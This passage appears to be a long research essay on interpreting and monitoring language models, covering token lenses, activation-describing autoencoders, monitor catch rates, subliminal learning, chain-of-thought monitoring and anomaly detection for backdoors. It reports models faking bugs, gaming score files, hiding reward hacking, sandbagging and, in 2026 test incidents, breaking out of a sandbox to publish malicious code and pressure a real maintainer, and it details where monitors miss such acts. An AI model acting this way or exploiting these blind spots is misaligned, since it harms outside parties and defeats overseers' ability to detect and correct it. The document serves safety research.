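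To see what else lies outside the J-space, the researchers compared it with the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Excluding features that simply produce the next token, only about 15% aligned with a few lens directions, even at the best layer. The features that aligned least were mostly for bookkeeping, such as tracking the variable in a loop that counts down or the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

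People can describe these bookkeeping features clearly in English. The features are outside the J-space because the model isn't disposed to say anything in particular when they are active. The lens also sometimes returns words that the researchers can't make sense of. So the J-space is a poor measure of what people can interpret, and the 10% figure doesn't estimate how much of a model people could describe.

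The features outside the J-space are mostly bookkeeping, but in a dictionary this large, even a small fraction of exceptions could be many features. If 85% of a million features lie outside the J-space and one in 10,000 of those matters for safety, 85 safety-relevant features lie outside it. The dictionary also omits whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that reading the J-space is enough to catch misbehaviour. They point out that a harmful habit could become as automatic as breaking lines, and might then bypass the J-space in the same way.

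### Concepts longer than one token

The lens can only read out single tokens, but this limitation is easier to fix. In the blackmail scenario, the readout contained "black", which a reader had to recognise as the start of "blackmail". A concept spread over many tokens might not be recognisable.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions of the original lens. For the *template lens*, they had Claude write passages that each led naturally up to one of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages and calculated the direction that best distinguished that word from the others. Unlike the original lens, this version worked about equally well for short and long words. When the researchers swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model answered "German" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*.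 But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early and missed the steps in between.

The *oracle lens* uses a second model, trained to propose short phrases whose directions add up to something close to the activation. In the blackmail scenario, one of its phrases was "blackmail him by revealing". This is a clear improvement on "black", since it begins to show who might do what to whom. An ordinary readout is only a bag of words, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has connected them.

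A search that starts from words will also miss any shared format that isn't verbal. Some results suggest that the lens captures its target only roughly. In the early part of the middle layers, the dictionary features that best matched the J-space were amplified even more than the lens directions. Swapping small numbers at normal strength failed in all 48 trials, while swapping countries worked in 42 of 48. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers inside the J-space in a way that doesn't match the number tokens.

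### A comparison with the brain

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness, which holds that most processing in the brain happens separately and unconsciously, and that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In their commentary on the research, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark because a similar division seems to have emerged in a language model that nobody designed to have one. They had discussed drafts with Anthropic's team and suggested experiments, so their commentary is not an outside replication.

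In one experiment inspired by their suggestions, the model read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently used this representation, which can be put into words, to avoid saying "France".

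Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. People can hold only three or four things in working memory, though they suspect that the model's figure of 25 counts many facets of the same idea. The brain sustains a thought with loops of activity, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once. They also warn that people often invent explanations of their own thinking. Similarly, in earlier research on Claude, the model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. The model may be able to report an intermediate result and still be wrong about how it got there.

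### What the lens found in audits

The lens has already picked up things that models didn't say. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared when it wrote that it would add the bug. In another test, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the readout included "manipulation".

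Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The tokens "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout as it began to answer ordinary requests, including "What is 17 times 23?". Neither token appeared in the readout of a comparison model without the hidden objective. A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer a routine request for a program to check credit card numbers, its readout included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

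The researchers knew what these two models had learned and used that knowledge to choose which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice "bias" among two dozen other tokens and work out why it mattered.

In the blackmail scenario, removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts from none in 180 runs to 13, though in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. The removed directions had therefore been affecting the model's behavior, but their content was also often visible in its reasoning. The model stated there that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs before the removal and 3% afterwards.

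### Describing a whole activation in prose

A more ambitious method produces several sentences about each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

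‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. It starts at around 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

These figures are far higher than the lens's 10%, but the methods measure different things.

| What researchers rebuilt | What they built it from | Variance explained |
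|---|---|---|
| A whole activation | About 25 token directions | At most 10% |
| A vector for one concept | 16 token directions | 6–7% |
| A probe for an unspoken step | 25 token directions | About 10–15% |
| An activation, rescaled so that all directions vary equally | A short list of phrases (oracle lens) | 31% |
| A whole activation | Up to about 500 tokens of prose, interpreted by a trained network | 60–80% |

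The lens can only add up fixed directions, while the reconstructor is a large network that has learned which activations tend to go with which texts. Given a description that identifies the passage as a recipe and its last word as "butter", the reconstructor can fill in much of what the description leaves out, including details nobody has put into words. So even if the reconstruction explains 70% of the variance, a person who read the description wouldn't necessarily understand 70% of the activation.

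The descriptions have still helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

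In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation supported this. The descriptions have also revealed unspoken suspicions of being tested, which matters for monitoring.

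Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent use the method to investigate the model that hid its attempts to exploit its scoring system. The agent could find the root cause without seeing any of that model's training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for particular quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. But the result depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned the quirks but never the scoring system.

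The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were true, compared with 24% of claims about its details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens, since repeated claims are more often true. Claims about the model's thinking, such as whether it suspected something, can't be checked against the text, so they need other evidence, like experiments that change the model's situation or its activations.

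In one such experiment, researchers gave the model a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user request for an odd one. They edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The description had evidently captured something the model was using, though the model's behaviour in this test was sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

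### Must Carthage be destroyed?

Before the main training, Claude reads many passages and guesses what a model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer and the other network both learn from these guesses, so the verbalizer's descriptions might reflect Claude's ideas about how models think.

Other researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," a version of a famous line by the Roman senator Cato, to every one of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to end every description with this sentence, but the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training. A sentence that is always the same can't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another, and it uses up space in a description of limited length. When Claude expressed a love of Carthage more subtly in its guesses,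 training removed nearly all of that too.

In the next, less reassuring test, the researchers told Claude to make false guesses. After training, the descriptions explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a verbalizer that had started with honest guesses. Yet only 0.7% of their claims were true of the text. Even when the verbalizer started with honest guesses, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

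The reconstructor may be able to rebuild activations from false descriptions because even these usually quote the last word of the passage correctly. A verbalizer trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which deals with that last word, explained 67% of the variance. In principle, false descriptions could also work as a code. If the verbalizer described every passage about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly, while a human reader would be wrong every time.

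These experiments used a small model and less training data than Anthropic did, and the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the wording probably contained no elaborate secret code. But paraphrasing wouldn't expose the code about cats and dogs, because it preserves the false meaning. Researchers therefore have to test whether a description is true of the model, even when another network can use it to reconstruct the activation accurately.

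### An experiment on the remainder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model might be unable to verbalise some information. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it. How much safety risk the legibility definition creates depends on whether the part of an activation that descriptions leave out can contain anything that functions like a goal.

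Researchers could test this by training an agent to sabotage code belonging to one particular company, then running it twice on the same task, changing only the owner's name. They would describe the activations in both runs, keep only the claims that passed independent tests, and rebuild as much of each activation as those claims allowed. The rebuilt part is the worded part, and whatever is left over is the remainder. They would then combine the worded part from one run with the remainder from the other at every position, because the model can look back at earlier positions. They would also hold the worded part fixed in later layers so that the remainder couldn't change it.

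| Worded part from | Remainder from | If the worded part controls the sabotage | If the remainder controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | Sabotage run | Works honestly | Sabotages the code |
| Sabotage run | Honest run | Sabotages the code | Works honestly |

Swapping the remainders is better than deleting them, because removing most of a model's activation may itself make the model fail. The researchers would also need to swap parts between two honest runs to check that mixing activations from different runs does not itself disrupt the model.

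Researchers should repeat the test as training continues. An agent that has sabotaged code only a few times may have to work out what to do, and the experiments on two-step questions suggest that this would involve content that can be put into words. After thousands of repetitions, the behaviour might become automatic, and the activity behind it might no longer be expressible in words. If that activity could still be put into words, and this held for many different trained-in goals, then counting only human-interpretable representations as beliefs and goals would probably exclude little that matters in such models.

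If the sabotage depended on the remainder, every tested description of the agent's activations could be true and harmless while the agent kept damaging the code. The researchers could then block the agent's usual method and see whether the same remainder led it to find another. If it did, they would have good evidence of a goal that their descriptions had missed, though they might still be able to put it into words with a better tool.

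## What a monitor built on readable concepts would miss

Safety teams usually start monitoring a model before they fully understand its thinking. They list the dangers they can name, such as deception, manipulation and power seeking, and collect labelled examples of each. They then train a detector on most of the examples and test it on the rest. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitoring, like much interpretability research, relies on categories that people can already specify.

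The legibility definition can affect a detector even if nobody on the team building it accepts the definition. A state that nobody can interpret gets no label, so it is missing from both the training and test examples, and the test can't show that the detector misses it.

### A monitor that scores 90% and catches 72%

Suppose a coding agent causes 1,000 harmful episodes. In 800 of them, the harm depends on internal states that people can interpret, such as a plan to deceive the user. A monitor built on readable concepts catches 90% of those, or 720, and none of the other 200, so it catches 72% overall. But the team could label only the readable episodes for its validation test, so it measured a catch rate of 90%.

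In general,

overall catch rate = r·q + (1 − r)·c

where r is the share of harmful episodes that run through readable states, q is the catch rate for those episodes and c is the catch rate for the rest. Validation measures only q. In practice c may be above zero, because an unreadable cause can still produce a readable lie along the way. If c were 50%, the monitor would catch 82% overall.

Improving the detector helps less than the team would expect. Raising q from 90% to 99% brings the overall rate to only 79%, and that rate cannot exceed 80% while c is zero.

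The gap widens if the team uses the monitor to decide what to fix. If the team retrains the agent until all 720 detected episodes stop happening, 280 remain and the monitor catches none of them. The alarms stop, which looks like success, and the validation result is still 90%.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows r for a real model. A team could learn something about r by collecting harmful episodes found by other means, such as code review or reports of damage, and counting how many the monitor had flagged. Real incidents are useful for this partly because nobody chose them to suit the monitor. If code review found 300 episodes without favouring the readable kind, the monitor in the example should have flagged about 216 of them, or 72%.

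### Causes that a list of names leaves out

A monitor built on readable concepts would most obviously miss a harmful cause that nobody has named, though there is little evidence that such causes exist. AlphaZero apparently used chess concepts that grandmasters lacked, but no one has confirmed that anything comparable causes harmful behaviour in a language model.

There is much better evidence that a name can describe only part of what a representation responds to, as with the "coffee" feature that also responded to "coffin". A "deception" feature that responded to lies told to a user but not to misleading test results would pass any validation that used only such lies as examples of deception.

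*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a similar doubt about probes that seem to read a model's final answer from its activations while it is still reasoning. Researchers usually report these results at positions where the model may also be about to write a candidate answer, so a probe said to show what the model has decided could be tracking what it will write next. To find out whether the activations carry the final answer or the candidate, the paper trains a second probe of the same kind to predict the candidate.

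A cause might also be spread over many features, each too weak to notice. Imagine that 400 features each rise by a fifth of a standard deviation when an agent is about to sabotage its work. If the monitor's threshold for a feature gives false alarms in 1% of harmless cases, any one of the 400 would detect only 1.7% of the sabotage. If the features vary independently, though, their sum rises by

(400 × 0.2) / √400 = 4 standard deviations

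and a threshold on the sum would detect 95% of the sabotage with the same rate of false alarms. Someone checking the features one by one would see almost nothing, while a probe trained on labelled sabotage could learn to add them up. The probe would fail only if nobody had labelled that kind of sabotage.

The evidence that this happens is indirect. Sparse autoencoders spread single concepts, such as years, over many entries, but it is still a guess that harmful tendencies in large models are spread out the same way.

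### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

Models can also pass traits to one another through text that looks meaningless to people. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes names cats when asked for its favourite animal.

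Filtering the data did not prevent this. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues' format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining samples. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

The numbers seem to carry traces of the teacher's altered state rather than a coded message about cats. The student inherits the trait only if it was built from the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on rare "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. Excluding those positions from training removes most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that the data does not preserve the structure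 of meaning in the teacher's instructions.

This is evidence of a blind spot, because a person or a filter looking for references to cats would approve the training data. But the trait itself is ordinary, and researchers can find it in the student by asking about it, comparing the student's activations before and after training, or looking for it in the change to the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* finds it in the weight change using the base model's directions for words, without needing the training data.

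Testing only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 colours and found that students could also become more likely to name related colours.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they trained those through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning procedure. Traits also don't seem to build up as models train one another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through successive students and found that they faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

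Pierucci and colleagues suggest that interacting agents might spread distinctions that no person understands. That goes well beyond these results, which concern familiar traits and occur only when one model trains on another's output.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, recommends investing in this method but warns that it already misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

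Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions that have to hold for the method to work:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. The text is in readable human language.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that shows up in the text.
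5. Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions alone.

Readability is only one of these conditions, and models don't always meet it. Davies and Bearman cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, on training models not to scheme, as evidence that reasoning can become illegible. A reader who sees gibberish at least knows that something is missing. If a model used a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense, a reader could follow every sentence and still misunderstand the plan.

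A readable chain of thought may also leave out most of the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although it found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reported an indicator for all five conditions, although each indicator was reported by at least one company.

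The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view from its own pre-deployment tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

### Detecting a test without mentioning it

A monitor that reads text can also miss *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

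In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this awareness in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described the model's conversation partner as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the probe could distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. The probe's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen benchmark question as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in every model.

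The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model checked three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark questions and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies.

The probe may have detected something other than an unstated belief that the model was being tested. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, and a probe could tell them apart even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation. If the probe measured a belief that models sometimes mention, its score should be higher on the questions where they mention it. But the correlation between the score and these mentions stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models the best result was no better than for a random direction.

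The direction does have some connection with what models say about tests, even if it isn't a clean measure of what they have concluded. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, models talked more about being tested, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A safety team would probably underestimate evaluation awareness if it relied on the models' text, and might be measuring the style of the questions if it relied on the probe. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

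### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, a series of incidents let researchers compare what models said with what they did. Anthropic had Claude models attempt exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models able to reach the real internet. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to systems unrelated to the exercise.

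Anthropic was most concerned by an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model then used to get into that company's live database. Its chain of thought contained repeated claims that the model was in a simulation.

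At first, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that the model had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged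 that they might in about 88% of its answers, but the figure later fell almost to zero. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) if the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

The model's readable, stated belief that it was in a simulation also had surprisingly little influence on what it did until the evidence against that belief was explicit. When the model was about to commit to the plan, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

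Anthropic also used the method that describes activations in prose. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the descriptions suggested the environment was real. This could mean the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in July during a test by UK AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, although no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports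 that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. Models working on long tasks periodically summarise their progress, and the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

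Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This mismatch depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, a monitor looking for such reasoning would have found none.

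"Real", "simulated" and "harmful" are everyday ideas, and Mythos 5 could apply them sensibly when researchers asked in the right way, so none of this is evidence of alien concepts. But because the model's reports about its situation were unreliable, a safety team could have understood every concept it was using and still drawn the wrong conclusion from its reasoning.

The same thing happened to one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the chain of thought after the event. When the company ran it on the incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, but it caught the others. Anthropic also hadn't anticipated the incidents in its tests before release, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. This is another example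 of the validation problem, although here anyone could have described the danger in advance.

### Would the methods have found a larger risk?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

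They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

Their doubt matters even if Anthropic's conclusion was correct. Suppose a team puts the chance of a dangerous hidden goal at 10% before an audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the team believes the audit would find such a goal 90% of the time, a clean result lowers its estimate to 1.1%. If the audit would really find the goal only 72% of the time, the chance is 3%, nearly three times the team's estimate. An audit that could never find the goal would leave the chance at 10%, however many clean results it produced.

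### Watching what the model does

The best reply to all these worries is that harmful acts are visible whatever caused them. A monitor can block an agent from deleting a database without deciding what counts as a belief, whether the agent is acting on a readable plan or on a representation nobody can describe.

The incidents support this reply. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The cyberattack classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. These safeguards were off during the exercises, as is usual when developers measure what a model can do.

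But an act can leave a clear record that nobody examines. One of the four incidents took place in January and left a readable record, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, when it was too late to block anything.

Some harm is also too gradual to see in any one action. Anthropic's risk report deals separately with *diffuse sandbagging*, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Suppose an agent that helps with safety research lowers the success rate of its experiments from 50% to 48%. No single failure would look suspicious. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a team would need almost 10,000 of the agent's experiments and as many from a comparable agent known to be trying its best, which the team probably doesn't have.

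Harm can also come long after the act that causes it. An agent might write a flaw into a program that causes no damage until someone uses the program in an unusual way a year later. When the agent writes the code, the act is visible but the harm isn't, so the monitor has to judge what the code is for. Similarly, a trait that passes from one model to the next through training data may not affect behaviour until the new model is in use.

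An action monitor can fail on hard-to-judge work even when it has immediate access to every action. If an agent recommends one research direction over another, the recommendation is the only action to check, and a reviewer who can't tell which direction is better can't tell from reading it whether the advice is honest or sabotage. Evidence about the model's reasons would help most in these cases, and leaving out reasons that nobody can yet interpret would do the most harm.

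### The cost of suspecting everything

A team that treated every unexplained state as a possible danger, to avoid missing anything, would be overwhelmed by alarms. If 300,000 features in a dictionary of a million had no adequate explanation, and each was active on one token in 10,000, an average of 30 unexplained features would be active at every token.

An alarm that responded only to unusual activity in those features would be more practical but would still produce many false alarms. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example checks 10 million episodes, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 72 of them, and if it also flags 1% of the harmless episodes, it produces about 1,400 false alarms for each harmful episode it catches. If a broader alarm catches the remaining 28 but flags a further 5% of harmless episodes, it adds about 18,000 false alarms for each additional harmful episode caught.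 People who have to review that many will soon start to dismiss them without looking closely.

Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on who does it. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This turned up the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity, which is more than two million flags for each incident. No team of people could have read them all. But the company's earlier search, which covered only about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four.

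The response to an alarm can also vary with the strength of the evidence. Keeping a detailed log or having a second model review the work causes little disruption, so a team could do either for a wide range of unexplained states. Stopping an agent mid-task is much more disruptive, so it makes sense to require evidence that the state affects something important.

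## Whether a state can be watched without being named

The legibility definition would do less harm if a safety team could reliably detect dangerous states that it can't describe. Detecting such a state could still set off an alarm and stop an action, even if the state didn't count as a goal. The team would need a detection method that doesn't start from a description of the state.

### Flagging unusual reasons

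The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed such a method in 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there, but it would predict the same picture if a thief were about to swap in a good fake. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to tell these cases apart by how the model reaches its prediction:

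1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's computation produces that prediction on the trusted set.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

This method flags odd processing, whereas ordinary outlier detection flags odd inputs. It can therefore raise an alarm on a normal-looking input, and it needn't raise one just because an input is strange.

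Researchers can flag a prediction made for an unusual reason without knowing what the reason is. Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the model predicts a diamond because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.5% because a locked door stops the thief, and in 0.5% because of a mechanism that researchers can't identify. They are confident that tricks account for no more than 1% of the trusted cases, so any group of mechanisms covering at least 99% might include all the mechanisms that aren't tricks. The first two mechanisms cover 99.5%, so the unidentified one might be a trick, and the researchers should raise an alarm whenever a prediction depends on it. The same rule flags any harmless mechanism that is equally rare.

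In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center expects an algorithm, rather than people, to read the explanation of a network and use it to answer questions about the network. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Such an algorithm might even estimate the risk of behaviour that nobody has seen. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one case by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ tries, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million tries in total.

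In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, describes how this might expose an attempt to take over. The algorithm's estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when the attempt begins, even though the algorithm would never output the words "trying to take over". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and ARC can't yet fully explain even very simple networks. Anomaly detection is mostly on hold. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one ARC researcher, lists it as optional and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

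### What working detectors can do

Other researchers have built cruder detectors that don't need a theory of explanation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) takes probe readings from every layer on trusted examples, then measures how far a new example's readings x lie from them:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average trusted reading and Σ records how the readings vary together. An unusual combination of readings can therefore count as distant even if each reading is normal on its own.

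Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this kind of test harder. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the Alice group. The researchers then tested the detectors on hard questions with new names from both groups and scored how well they ranked faulty cases above normal ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

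For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. It was only 0.53 on judging sentiment and 0.49 on questions about city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty behaviour in both of those tasks. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

One of these detectors directly tests whether states can be watched without being named. It counted the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that activated on the new example but had never activated on the trusted ones, which didn't require knowing what any feature meant. Its average score on Llama was 0.74. The dictionary didn't help much, since measuring distance in the raw activations scored about the same, and the two methods' scores were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers.

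Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without looking at activations. They make many slightly altered versions of the network's weights, w, and record how well each version still predicts the original outputs. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, changes that damage one should tend to damage the other. The score for a new input x is

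average over trusted examples z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where ŷ is the original model's own output for x and ℓ is the error. A low correlation means that the trusted examples don't account for the output.

They tested this on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that occur only when a trigger is present. On language models, they compared it with four detectors that use activations:

| Trigger for the hidden behaviour | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues' method |
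|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to look normal in the activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The experiments on image classifiers used a rating that is 1 if a defence stops every attack without hurting normal accuracy and 0.5 if it achieves nothing. The proposed method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, it scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the next best. These ratings assume the best possible alarm threshold, which an operator facing an unknown attack would have to guess.

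A detector with a high ranking score can still miss many anomalies. If its outputs for normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a ranking score of 0.98 catches about 72% of anomalies while falsely flagging 1% of normal cases. With a ranking score of 0.76, it catches about 9% at the same false alarm rate.

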